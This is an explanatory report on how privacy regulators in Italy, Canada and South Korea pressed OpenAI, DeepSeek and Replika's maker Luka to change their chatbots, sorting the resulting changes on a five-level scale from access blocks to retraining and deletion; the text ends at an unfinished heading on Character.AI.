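# What privacy regulators' actions against deployed AI models show about forcing changes in model behaviour

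## What privacy regulators can order, and what counts as changing a model

Privacy regulators are public authorities that enforce privacy or data protection law, such as Italy's Garante, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Brazil's ANPD and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC). Since 2020 they have suspended chatbots, ordered a facial recognition company to delete people's facial data, handled complaints about false statements and tested what image generators produce. Much of the law they rely on predates OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and covers the handling of personal information, not the behaviour of AI models. How far a regulator can change a released AI system therefore depends on what the law allows it to order and which part of the system the company alters in response.

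### Why a chatbot falls under privacy law

Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since 2018, personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, even if it is public or false. "Processing" covers almost anything an organisation does with such data, including collecting, storing, using, disclosing or erasing it. The GDPR also applies to a company with no office in the EU if it offers a service to people there, paid or free, and processes their data in doing so. The UK has its own version of the law.

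A chatbot processes personal data in its training, in its conversations with users and in its answers. The most detailed official account comes from Canada, where the federal commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta spent three years investigating ChatGPT. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) presents their findings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began.

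The first stage of training used trillions of words of text, more than 99% of it from publicly accessible sources. OpenAI removed some kinds of website but not social media, and probably not discussion forums. The regulators concluded that the data necessarily included medical information, opinions about other people and information about children. They rejected OpenAI's description of the presence of personal information as incidental, though they accepted that the company was not specifically looking for it.

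Users then add more personal information by telling a chatbot about themselves and others. OpenAI used some of these conversations for further training after detaching them from user accounts, and kept them for up to three years.

The answers are the part closest to model behaviour. When the Canadian investigators tested ChatGPT, it wrongly said that an academic had taken part in a research project, and repeated the claim when asked to confirm it. OpenAI argued that Canadian privacy laws do not cover answers that users generate for personal or domestic purposes. The regulators replied that this exemption protects individuals, not a company running a commercial service.

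The GDPR rule most relevant to such answers is the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d). Personal data must be accurate, and a company must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct errors without delay, taking into account its purposes for using the data. That condition leaves room to argue about how accurate a chatbot has to be. Other laws are narrower. Quebec's accuracy rule applies only when an organisation uses the information to make a decision about the person, so Quebec's regulator made no finding on accuracy in the ChatGPT case.

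### What regulators can order

In the European Union, Article 58(2) of the GDPR gives every national regulator the same set of corrective powers. The ones that matter most for AI systems are these:

| Power | What the regulator does | Possible effect on a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tells a company that planned processing is likely to break the law | None unless the company acts on it |
| Reprimand | Declares that processing has broken the law | None unless the company acts on it |
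| Compliance order | Requires the company to make its processing lawful, where appropriate in a specified manner and by a deadline | Could reach any part of the system, depending on the wording |
| Temporary or definitive limitation, including a ban | Restricts or stops processing | Suspension of the service or of training |
| Erasure order | Requires the company to erase personal data | Deletion of stored data; the effect on a trained model is less certain |
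| Fine | Requires payment, alone or alongside another measure | None by itself |

The compliance order is the most flexible of these powers. Article 58 does not mention models, filters or retraining, but regulators can specify how a company must comply, so they could in principle require a filter or retraining if they can justify it as a way of making the processing lawful. The company can challenge the order in court. Regulators can also demand information, carry out audits, and obtain access to personal data, premises and equipment. In cross-border cases, the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU establishment is the lead authority.

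Canada's federal commissioner has much weaker tools. Under section 13 of the Government of Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), or PIPEDA, the commissioner issues a report of findings and recommendations, and may ask the company to describe what it has done about the recommendations or explain why it has done nothing. The Federal Court, not the commissioner, can order an organisation to correct its practices and can award damages, under section 16. The commissioner can also sign a compliance agreement with a company, but section 17.1 then bars the commissioner from asking the Court for a hearing on the matters the agreement covers.

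Provincial regulators in British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec can issue binding orders. British Columbia's commissioner, for example, can order a company to stop collecting or using personal information unlawfully and to destroy what it has already collected. The company has 30 days to comply or seek judicial review.

The difference mattered in the case of Clearview AI, a New York facial recognition company. On 3 February 2021 the federal commissioner and the three provincial regulators jointly recommended that Clearview stop offering its service in Canada, stop collecting Canadians' images and delete those it held. When Clearview refused, the federal commissioner could not compel it to comply, but the provincial regulators could. Each issued a binding order for its own province on 14 December 2021 (Xu, 2022, *B.C., Alberta and Quebec Privacy Regulators Issue Binding Orders*).

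Regulators that can issue orders do not always do so. In the ChatGPT case, the regulators of British Columbia and Alberta held that OpenAI had not obtained, and could not obtain, the consent their laws require for data scraped from the web. They declared the complaint "unresolved", according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT*, while the federal commissioner called it "conditionally resolved". Yet the two provincial regulators issued no order with the report and instead joined the federal commissioner in making recommendations and monitoring what OpenAI had promised.

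The federal position may change under Bill C-36, which the government tabled on 15 June 2026. The bill would replace PIPEDA, allow fines of up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue, and give enforcement to a body other than the Privacy Commissioner. According to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026), the law would probably take effect in about 2030. The bill was still before Parliament in mid-September (Rijo, *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, 2026).

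### The parts of a deployed system

A chatbot that the public can use is a trained model with other software around it, and a company can make changes in either.

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, software splits text into tokens, and the model learns to predict the next one. Tokens are words or pieces of words converted into numbers. The model stores what it learns in its weights, a very large set of numbers that represent statistical relationships between tokens. In the next stage, fine-tuning, the company adjusts the weights to make the model more useful and less likely to give harmful answers. Human trainers write examples of good responses and rank several responses to the same prompt so that further training favours the better ones. Fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse certain requests, such as one for someone's home address.

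To answer a question, the model produces one token after another, each time taking account of the question and of what it has written so far. It does not look up a record about the person. This is why correcting a chatbot is harder than correcting a database. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that the influence of any one piece of training data spreads across billions of weights through repeated adjustments, and that no index links the data to the weights. The regulators accepted that it may be "almost impossible" to guarantee that a false statement will never reappear. (Whether the weights themselves count as personal data is a separate legal dispute.)

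The surrounding software offers more places to intervene. Suppose a user asks for a biography of a local doctor. The interface controls whether this user can reach the service at all, and displays any notices. An input filter can check the question against a blocklist of names or details that the company wants to keep out of answers. The system may run a web search and give the results to the model, which writes an answer or a refusal. An output filter can check that text before the user sees it. A change at any of these points can alter what the user reads about the doctor, and most such changes do not alter the model's weights.

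### Five levels of change

The scale used here for every case sorts changes by how deep into the system they go:

| Level | What the company changes | Example | Different answer to the same request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Access | Who can reach the service, and where | Withdrawing a chatbot from one country | No |
| 2. Notices, settings and age checks | What it tells users, what they can choose, and how it checks their age | A switch that keeps conversations out of training | No |
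| 3. Filters, refusals and search | What a finished model may give out, or looks up first | A blocklist | Yes |
| 4. Training or retraining | What the model learns from, or what it has learned | Masking names in training data | Often, but perhaps only in the next model |
| 5. Deletion | Whether the data or the model still exists | Destroying a database or a model | Yes if the model goes; not necessarily if only the data goes |

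Only a change in what the system outputs or refuses for the same request counts as a behaviour change. Levels 1 and 2 can still matter a great deal to the people they protect, and a higher level does not mean a better result. For example, blocking a service in a country stops all its harmful answers there at once, while masking names in training data does nothing for people using a model trained earlier.

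Companies often teach refusals through fine-tuning, which alters the weights. This report still places refusals at level 3, because their purpose is to withhold an answer, not to change what the model learned about a person. Fine-tuning that aims to replace a false statement with a correct one is level 4. Changes at levels 4 and 5 can also occur separately. For example, OpenAI developed a tool that masks identifying details before training, which is a level 4 change, but the company still keeps the unmasked data.

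A country-wide block belongs at level 1, even though it looks drastic, because people in the country get no answers and everyone else gets the same answers as before. Clearview told the Canadian regulators that it had stopped offering its service in Canada in July 2020. In December 2021 it had still not deleted Canadians' images or stopped processing them, according to McMillan's *Clearview AI Ordered to Comply with Provincial Regulators’ Privacy Recommendations*, a law firm's summary of the orders. If a company later changes its model to get a block lifted, that second change needs its own entry.

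A disclaimer can be level 2 or level 3. ChatGPT's interface displays the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." This is level 2 because it leaves the answer unchanged, whether true or false. The Canadian investigators found it in small grey type at the bottom of the page, below the box where users type and not next to the answer. They also saw warnings inside some answers, such as advice to check news sources, but these sometimes disappeared as the conversation went on. The regulators recommended making such warnings systematic. A company that did so by changing what the model writes, or by automatically adding text to its answers, would be making a level 3 change, although it might use the same word for this and for a notice in a press release.

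When OpenAI cannot correct a false statement about someone, it can put that person's name on a blocklist. Filters then stop ChatGPT from answering questions about the person or displaying the name. This is a real change in behaviour, at level 3, although the model's weights stay the same. After a valid erasure request, OpenAI also keeps the person's details out of future training runs, so one request can lead to a level 3 change now and a level 4 change in a later model. OpenAI can make either change only if it can verify that the information belongs to the person asking, which is difficult for anyone with a common name.

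### Five questions for every case

The level shows what kind of change a regulator obtained. Judging how much the regulator achieved takes five further questions:

1. What did the regulator demand?
2. What did the company change?
3. In which countries did the change apply?
4. How many days did it take, counting from which event?
5. Who verified the change, and did it last?

A company's commitments can differ widely from a regulator's recommendations. The Canadian regulators recommended that OpenAI stop collecting training data from sources rich in personal information, including social media and forums, and that it "untrain" its models or demonstrate why it could not. OpenAI's commitments were mostly about notices, explanations, data exports and retention, alongside measures it had already introduced, such as the masking tool. The federal commissioner acknowledged that the commitments differed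 in many respects from the recommendations and accepted them anyway. When a company makes a change during an investigation, the public record often does not show whether it was responding to the regulator or had planned the change anyway.

Where a change applies tends to depend on the level at which it is made. OpenAI promised a blog post for Canadians, but masking names in training data affects everyone who uses the resulting model.

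The choice of starting event can completely change how fast regulators appear to get results. The provincial orders against Clearview came 314 days after the joint report, but Clearview withdrew from Canada about seven months before the report, while the investigation was still under way. Counting from the report would give that withdrawal, the regulators' quickest success, a negative time.

Verification is often the weakest part of the record. OpenAI refused the Canadian regulators' request to examine its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons. Investigators tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as ordinary users would between November 2023 and May 2024, but for the newer measures the federal commissioner relied largely on OpenAI's own statements and internal evaluations. OpenAI must now send quarterly reports, with supporting evidence, until it has met its commitments. An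 account of each case needs to state whether the regulator relied on the company's assurance, tested the model's answers or inspected the system, because these kinds of evidence differ greatly in strength.

It is even harder to establish whether a change lasted, because companies replace their models. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models the regulators had investigated, without applying its new measures to either. It told the regulators that it had built the measures into the successor models.

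## Suspending a service until conditions are met

Under the GDPR, a regulator can take a whole chatbot offline by ordering limits on its data processing, then offer to lift the order in return for changes. Italy's Garante did this to ChatGPT in spring 2023, about two months after using the same power against the companion chatbot Replika.

### Four weeks in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers, including up to 440 people in Italy. The Garante read about the bug in the press and opened an investigation. Ten days later it issued an emergency order. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the regulator's final decision in the case, gives four grounds for it:

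- OpenAI had not properly told users, or people whose data it had collected from the web, what it was doing with their data.
- It had no legal basis for training its models on that data.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms set a minimum age of 13, so children could receive unsuitable answers.

The last two grounds concern what ChatGPT tells people. The first two concern what OpenAI does with data, whatever the answers are like.

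The Garante's president signed the order alone on 30 March, under an urgency procedure, and the full panel ratified it on 8 April. In a message published by Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin, the lawyer Carlo Blengino objected that the president had not explained in the order why it could not wait for the panel to meet.

The order took effect when OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to report on what it had done, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy. The Decoder (2023) reported on 1 April that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government. The block was narrower than the order, which covered the data of everyone in Italy, not just ChatGPT's users there. The block did not remove Italians' details from the model, so someone in France could still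 ask about Italians who appeared in the training data.

OpenAI offered to meet the Garante on 3 April. Its executives spoke to the regulator's panel by video on 5 April, and the company sent letters on 6 and 7 April promising cooperation and asking the regulator to lift the order. The Garante answered on 11 April with nine conditions, published in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet the first seven by 30 April, and the order would stay in force until it did. The regulator said in its press release, Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), that meeting them would remove the urgency behind the order, but that the investigation would continue.

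On 28 April OpenAI wrote that it had met all seven conditions. ChatGPT was back in Italy the same day (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*), 29 days after the order and 17 days after the list of conditions. The same-day return left the Garante little time to check anything beyond OpenAI's letter.

### The nine conditions

The table groups the conditions by subject and places each on the five-level scale. The last column compares the wording of the order with what OpenAI reported. The Garante itself found a breach of only one condition, the information campaign.

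| Condition | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI did | Level | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy notice that covers training and appears before sign-up (points 1 and 4) | 30 April | Published a notice, linked it at sign-up and log-in, and showed existing users a pop-up | 2 | Yes |
| Consent or legitimate interest, not contract, as the legal basis for training on users' data (point 5) | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest | 2 | Yes, on paper |
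| Ways for non-users and users to object to the use of their data (points 2 and 6) | 30 April | Offered online forms | 2 | Yes |
| Correction of false personal data or, if that is impossible, erasure (point 3) | 30 April | Offered a form and an email address, and said it was still researching correction | 2, with level 3 or 4 changes for some individuals | In part |
| Age gate that excludes under-18s by declared age (point 7) | 30 April | Excluded under-13s, but let in 13- to 17-year-olds who declared parental consent | 2 | In part |
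| Age verification (point 8) | Plan by 31 May, in use from 30 September | Sent a list of options in May and chose a supplier in September | 2 | Mostly |
| Information campaign agreed with the Garante (point 9) | 15 May | Ran a campaign without the Garante's agreement | 2 | No |

The condition on legal basis was easy to meet. OpenAI had only to stop relying on its contract with users and name legitimate interest instead, a GDPR ground that allows a company to use data without consent unless people's own interests and rights outweigh the company's. In its final decision, the Garante found that OpenAI could not show it had identified any legal basis before launching ChatGPT. It left the harder question of whether legitimate interest can justify training on this data to the Irish regulator, the DPC, which had become OpenAI's lead authority when the company set up in Ireland.

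The record links the objection form for non-users to the Garante's intervention more clearly than any other change on the list. Users had been able to keep their conversations out of training since ChatGPT's launch by contacting OpenAI's support staff, and since February 2023 through an online form. Non-users had no such option, and OpenAI confirmed at a hearing in April 2024 that it had introduced one for them only after the Garante intervened.

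The correction condition is the only one that deals directly with false answers. It allowed OpenAI to erase a person's data if correction was impossible with current technology. In April 2023 OpenAI could offer only a way to submit requests. By November it was telling the Garante that it corrected some errors through further training (a level 4 change) and otherwise kept the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers (level 3). Both changes help only people who discover a false statement about themselves and complain.

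OpenAI's age gate was looser than the order required. The Garante had asked for a gate that would keep out anyone who gave an age under 18, and its press release referred to users declaring that they were adults. OpenAI admitted teenagers who ticked a box about parental consent. This was closer to the later condition on age verification, which allowed 13- to 17-year-olds in with a parent's permission, but the gate checked neither the permission nor the age. The Garante still let the service reopen, and later counted the gate in OpenAI's favour when it set a fine.

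Real age checks took longer to introduce. On 31 May OpenAI sent the Garante five possible methods, including Italy's public digital identity system and credit cards, and pointed out that Europe had no agreed standard. The Garante replied that the choice was OpenAI's. On 29 September, a day before the deadline, OpenAI announced that it had chosen Yoti, an age-checking firm. After a short trial, OpenAI settled on three methods: a selfie from which software estimates the user's age, a scan of an identity document, or a small temporary charge to a credit card. Yoti told OpenAI only whether the user had passed. Yoti reported an average error of 1.79 years for its selfie estimates, so the method would be least reliable for users close to an age limit.

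Of the conditions, the information campaign went worst. OpenAI was supposed to agree the content with the Garante and use television, radio, newspapers and the internet. On 15 May it reported an interview with its chief technology officer in *La Repubblica*, paid notices in two newspapers, a web page and a planned video. The Garante had approved none of this and objected three days later. OpenAI then offered television and radio messages, which the Garante judged in June to be below expectations. The Garante later attributed €5.68 million of a €15 million fine to this failure, but a court annulled the fine.

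### What changed in the answers, and where

None of the nine conditions required OpenAI to change ChatGPT's answers for all users. The Garante did not ask the company to reduce the rate of false statements, make ChatGPT refuse questions about private individuals, or retrain a model.

OpenAI did describe some wider measures during the investigation. It said it had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people other than public figures, and supplied screenshots as examples. At the 2024 hearing it also said the Garante's guidance had helped it improve its models from a data protection point of view. But it did not identify any particular change in the models' answers that resulted from the April conditions, and some of its safeguards were older than the suspension. The final decision relies on OpenAI's letters, documents and testimony, and reports no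 test in which the Garante asked the same questions before and after the suspension.

More than 18 months after the order, Garante Privacy described the problem of false statements as "tutt'altro che risolta" (far from resolved). It accepted that OpenAI had taken steps to reduce the effects, but treated the violation as continuing and sent it to Ireland along with the question of legal basis.

Several changes did spread beyond Italy. The Garante had asked for most of the tools to be available "at least" to people connecting from Italy, and OpenAI went further with some of them:

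- **Italy only:** the block, the information campaign and Yoti's age checks.
- **Europe:** the form for objection and erasure, and the form for keeping conversations out of training, which Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* describes as open to all European users.
- **Beyond Europe:** some of the measures announced on 28 April, according to the company's statement as quoted by VelvetMag (2023).

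In practice, one national regulator therefore obtained new rights for people in countries whose own regulators had ordered nothing. The measures that took OpenAI the most effort per user, such as checking identity documents, applied only in Italy.

### What the ban cost, and who got round it

The suspension gave economists an unusual chance to study a country's sudden loss of a chatbot. While it was still in force, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared 1,786 Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with 6,407 users in Austria and France. Their difference-in-differences design compared the change in Italy with the change in the other two countries over the same days, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all three equally.

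On an average day, about 2.4% of Italian developers with an organisational affiliation published a finished version of a program. The ban cut that by 1.2 percentage points in the first two business days. The study's headline result, that Italian developers' output fell by around 50%, rests on this measure alone. Broader measures of these developers' activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for developers without an affiliation. By the third business day, the effect had disappeared.

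A year later the two economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on either side of the ban. This time they found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, although Italians closed fewer "issues" (reported bugs and other listed tasks). Less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two business days of the ban, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. Experienced developers closed fewer issues but were otherwise largely unaffected.

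The new paper suggests that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down on complex work, but gives distraction by the chatbot as another possible cause. Either way, the first version's 50% figure should no longer be cited as the harm caused by the ban. The revised figures are limited too, because they cover only public code over a few days, when developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology.

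Share prices suggest a larger cost. WashU (2023) presented a working paper by researchers at its business school and the National University of Singapore as evidence that the ban had hurt Italian firms. During the ban, the shares of Italian companies more exposed to generative AI did about 8.7% worse than those of matched European companies, according to a summary by the investment firm Mirova, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*. This gap measures what investors expected, which may have included a longer ban or stricter rules, and not the work lost in four weeks.

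The evidence that some people evaded OpenAI's block is more consistent. A virtual private network, or VPN, makes a user appear to be in another country, which was enough to get past it. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that Italian search interest in VPNs on Google rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on 3 April, the first working day of the ban, and was about 21 points higher on average over that week. They also looked at Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The number of Italians using its bridges, which are harder-to-detect entry points, rose by roughly 10%, while use of its ordinary entry points barely changed. The revised paper also reports a sudden jump in evasion, but Kreitmeir and Raschky could not measure daily VPN use directly in either version, or show how many people reached ChatGPT this way.

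### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

The Garante used the same power in January 2025 against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that had suddenly become popular, and got a very different response. On 28 January it asked the two companies behind the service what data they collected and why, citing a possible risk to millions of people in Italy (announced in Garante Privacy's *IA* (2025)). The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

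On 30 January, the Garante found that the app was no longer in Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but that the website still worked and existing users could still log in. That day it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the companies behind DeepSeek had published a privacy policy only in English, had not explained their legal basis, stored data in China without the required safeguards and had not appointed a representative in the EU. The regulator called their reply wholly insufficient in a press release, *Artificial Intelligence* (Garante Privacy, 2025).

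The Garante called the limitation "definitive" in its order, although it issued the order urgently and opened an investigation at the same time. The order set no end date and listed no conditions for a return. It applied only to the companies and did not require internet providers to block the website. The only change the Garante verified was the app's removal from Italian stores, which came before the order and was at level 1. DeepSeek had also released the weights of its main models for public download, so other companies could keep offering them whatever happened to DeepSeek's own service.

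South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, had more success with DeepSeek. On its recommendation, the company suspended new downloads of its app on 15 February 2025. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. Downloads resumed on 28 April, 72 days later. By then DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy for Korean users, given them a way to keep their prompts out of training and stopped sending those prompts to a Chinese cloud company. As in Italy two years earlier, the regulator did not require changes to the model's answers as a condition of lifting the suspension.

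### Why the responses differed

Market size cannot explain much of the difference in how companies responded to suspensions. The Garante counted 1.8 million monthly ChatGPT users in Italy in March 2023, and it believed DeepSeek put the data of millions of Italians at risk. South Korea has a slightly smaller population than Italy, yet DeepSeek negotiated there and not in Italy.

A company's plans for the region probably matter more. OpenAI had started selling subscriptions in February 2023 and was already setting up an Irish subsidiary when the Garante acted. Many other regulators were also questioning it, and on 13 April the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, created a task force on ChatGPT. If OpenAI had refused to comply in Italy, it could have lost access to the rest of Europe. DeepSeek told the Garante that it had no business in Italy,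 but in South Korea it appointed a local representative and acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to the country's law.

South Korea's recommendation did not affect existing users and gave DeepSeek a way to return, while the Italian order did not. But the Garante's first order against OpenAI had not listed conditions either, and the Garante set them after OpenAI asked for a meeting and offered concessions. So DeepSeek may have stayed away because Italy offered no terms, or Italy may have offered none because DeepSeek denied that the law applied. With only three cases, it is hard to say which.

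### The case for and against suspension

The main argument for suspending a service is speed. OpenAI contacted the Garante within four days of the order and made most of the required changes within a month. The Canadian investigation of the same product took three years, and the Garante's final decision came 19 months after the suspension. The suspension also led OpenAI to give people who had never used ChatGPT a right to object, which it had not offered voluntarily.

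Suspension also gives a regulator bargaining power, but mostly while the service is offline. Two days before the deadline, OpenAI reported on all seven conditions for reopening. The one clear breach concerned the campaign, which was due after ChatGPT returned. The Garante had reserved the right to take further urgent action but did not suspend the service again over the campaign. A regulator that wants something difficult therefore has good reason to demand it before the service reopens.

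A suspension affects every user in the country, including those with no complaint, though people who can use a VPN may avoid it. The measured harm to Italian programmers was small, but Italy's ban lasted only four weeks and other tools remained available. A longer ban on a chatbot that people rely on more heavily could do much more harm.

The more serious objection is that a company can meet a regulator's conditions without fixing the problems that led to the suspension. The Garante suspended ChatGPT partly because OpenAI had no legal basis for training and because the chatbot made false statements about people. It let the service return once OpenAI had named a legal basis and opened a channel for complaints. The Garante could reply that it had lifted only the emergency measure and was still investigating the violations. It also could hardly have demanded accurate answers, because OpenAI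 maintained that no language model can be completely accurate, so the demand would have amounted to a permanent ban.

The Garante could have tested ChatGPT with the same questions about real people before and after the suspension, or required OpenAI to report how many correction requests it received and resolved. Its April order included neither measure.

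## Limiting who may use companion chatbots and what they say

A companion chatbot offers its user a continuing personal or romantic relationship. To protect children, a regulator can make the company keep them from using the chatbot, usually with an age check. This is a level 2 change, and anyone who passes the check gets the same replies as before. The regulator can also try to change what the chatbot says to its users, which takes a change at level 3 or 4. When the Garante blocked Replika in Italy in February 2023, it complained that children could use the chatbot and that it gave them unsuitable replies. Most of the requirements it later imposed concerned age checks and privacy notices.

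### Why the Garante blocked Replika

Luka, a San Francisco company, runs Replika, an app where users create a companion and choose whether it will be a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. Luka promoted the app as a way to improve mood and calm anxiety. Replika's paid subscription also offered sexting, according to Silicon UK's *Italian Regulator Bans AI Chatbot Replika Over Data Concerns*.

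On 2 February 2023 the Garante's president ordered Luka to stop processing the data of Replika users in Italy, using the same urgency procedure as in the ChatGPT case eight weeks later. The order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), relies on press reports of tests in which the chatbot gave replies unsuitable for children, and on app-store reviews by users who complained of sexual content. It does not quote any of Replika's conversations. The Garante also found that Luka asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and that nothing blocked users who said they were under age.

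Luka's own age rules for Replika were inconsistent. The two main app stores rated it for people over 17, while its terms of service let 13- to 17-year-olds use it with a parent's permission.

The GDPR has no rule against sexual remarks to a child, so the Garante had to base its case on how Luka processed data. It argued that children cannot enter into this kind of contract under Italian law, so Luka could not use a contract to justify processing their data. It also found that the privacy policy left out essential information, especially about children. It thought an app that affects people's moods could increase the risks for anyone emotionally fragile, including adults.

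Luka blocked the app and the website in Italy. On 31 March and again on 26 April, it asked the Garante to lift the order, and on 31 May it attended a hearing. On 22 June, 140 days after the order, the Garante agreed to suspend it if Luka met six conditions. OpenAI received its conditions 12 days after the order against ChatGPT.

### The age check after two years

On 14 July 2023 Luka told the Garante that it had met all six conditions. The Garante later examined the service itself and reported its findings in its final decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025).

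| Condition set in June 2023 | Level | What the Garante reported in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Updated privacy policy, shown before sign-up and before use | 2 | Clearer about legal basis, but only in English, with no storage periods and possibly misleading about data transfers to the US |
| Age gate on every registration page | 2 | Present, but users could change their date of birth afterwards without any check |
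| Cooling-off period, so that a rejected minor could not simply enter another date of birth | 2 | Lasted 24 hours, but did not work in a private browsing window |
| Easy ways to object to data use and to see, correct or delete data | 2 | No finding |
| Plan for keeping out under-18s, possibly by analysing their language | 2 | Replika reacted only when users stated plainly that they were under 18 |
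| Plan for letting users flag inappropriate replies, so that the chatbot would not repeat them | 3 or 4 | Users could flag replies, but the Garante could not tell what happened next |

The app's age checks had basic faults. A child who had lied about their age to register could later enter their real date of birth in their profile and keep the account. A child who failed the age check in a private browsing window could then register by giving a different email address, even an invented one. When a user said outright that they were under 18, the app asked them to confirm that they were over 18.

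The evidence here is stronger than in the ChatGPT case, where the Garante reported no before-and-after test, because this time it tried the age check and found ways around it. But it published the faults almost 21 months after Luka had said the work was finished, and the decision does not show how many children got past the check in the meantime.

Only the last condition in the table dealt with what Replika says. Luka told the Garante that it used flagged replies to improve its models. The Garante welcomed the flagging tool, admitted that it could not determine the tool's effect, and ordered nothing further on the subject.

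### A fine, an appeal and a second investigation

In its April 2025 decision, the Garante mostly judged Luka on the situation at the time of the block. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for each use of data, had not informed users properly and had not checked their ages. Luka had said that its mobile app had an age gate before the order, but the Garante found that it did not. The Garante also held that the lack of an agreed European standard for age checks did not excuse the company.

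In its finding on age, the Garante applied data protection law to a concern about child safety. Luka said Replika was only for adults, so any data Luka collected from children was more than the service needed. Collecting it broke the GDPR's data minimisation principle, which limits companies to the personal data necessary for their purpose. The Garante also cited the duty to build data protection into a product's design. It treated children's exposure to sexual replies, and foreign press reports of self-harm linked to the chatbot, as evidence of how serious the breach was.

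The Garante used the same reasoning to drop one of the charges. If Replika was not for children, Luka did not have to obtain valid consent for their data. In 2023, the Garante had pointed out that Luka's terms allowed some minors to use Replika.

The Garante fined Luka €5 million, according to the Garante's press release *AI* (19 May 2025). The regulator also gave the company 30 days to correct its privacy policy and repair the age check, and 60 days to report back. Luka appealed. The published decision still carries a note that the appeal is pending, which is why the Garante has left out the passages on the fine.

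The Garante also opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model behind Replika. It asked which kinds of personal data the company used, how the company had assessed the risks, and whether it had anonymized the data. The Garante has not announced a result.

The case depends partly on how Luka used its customers' conversations. Luka had told the Garante that it fine-tuned the model on users' reactions to replies, such as "love" or "offensive", and on short pieces of the surrounding conversation. It said that it first removed names and other identifying details and shuffled the pieces, so that it used no personal data for this purpose. But it named legitimate interest as its legal basis for developing the model, and it would need a legal basis only if personal data were involved at some stage. Unlike the first case, this investigation could reach level 4, because it concerns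 what the model learns from.

### The end of erotic role-play

In early February 2023, within days of the Italian order, Replika users in many countries found that their companions had begun to refuse erotic role-play (sexual scenes acted out in text). The change affected adults, many of whom had paid for the feature. It is the largest known change in Replika's conversation, but it was not among the Garante's conditions.

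Luka supplied some of the evidence that the order was a cause. In its letter of 31 March 2023, it told the Garante that only people who were already active users on 1 February could still have sexual conversations. It listed this restriction among the steps it was reporting with specific reference to the order. The restriction also matched the Garante's objection to sexual replies.

But the order covered only people in Italy, and Luka had already blocked their access. It did not require the company to change what adults in the United States could discuss with their companions. The company had a separate commercial reason to intervene, because in January, before the Garante acted, *Vice* had reported users' complaints that their Replika companions made unwanted sexual advances.

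Luka's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, told Reuters in March 2023 that the change had nothing to do with the Italian government's action or with pressure from investors, and that the company wanted to set its own safety and ethical standards. A company in this position has reasons to tell its customers that it acted on principle and its regulator that it responded to an order, so neither account establishes why Luka made the change.

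Luka's later actions weaken the case that the Garante influenced it. In late March Kuyda announced that people who had joined before 1 February could go back to the earlier version of their companion. Luka therefore restored erotic role-play to existing customers while the Italian order was still in force. A few days later it described the same arrangement to the Garante as a restriction. The cut-off date was one day before the order, so Luka may have already planned the change, or it may have picked a convenient date later.

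The order may have hastened the change, but the record does not show that the Garante caused it. The Garante's influence was clearer in June, when Luka promised after the hearing that once Replika returned to Italy, users there would have a free version and a paid version with romantic but no sexual content. That would have been a level 3 change for adults in one country. Eight days later, the Garante left the promise out of its conditions, and its final decision does not report any test of whether Luka kept it.

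The sudden removal also distressed some users. In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) studied the removal as a natural experiment, then ran controlled experiments. They found that many users felt the update had replaced their companion with someone else. The more strongly people felt this, the more they mourned the old companion and the less they valued the new one. In a further experiment, users of companion apps reported feeling closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend.

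People who discuss their companions online are probably more attached to them than most users, so this evidence cannot show how common the distress was. It also cannot show whether the change protected any children. But the Garante had named emotionally fragile people as a group at risk, and the update probably hurt some of them. A regulator that demands a change in a companion's behaviour may need to ask the company to warn users in advance and make the change gradually.

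### Character.AI closes its chats to teenagers

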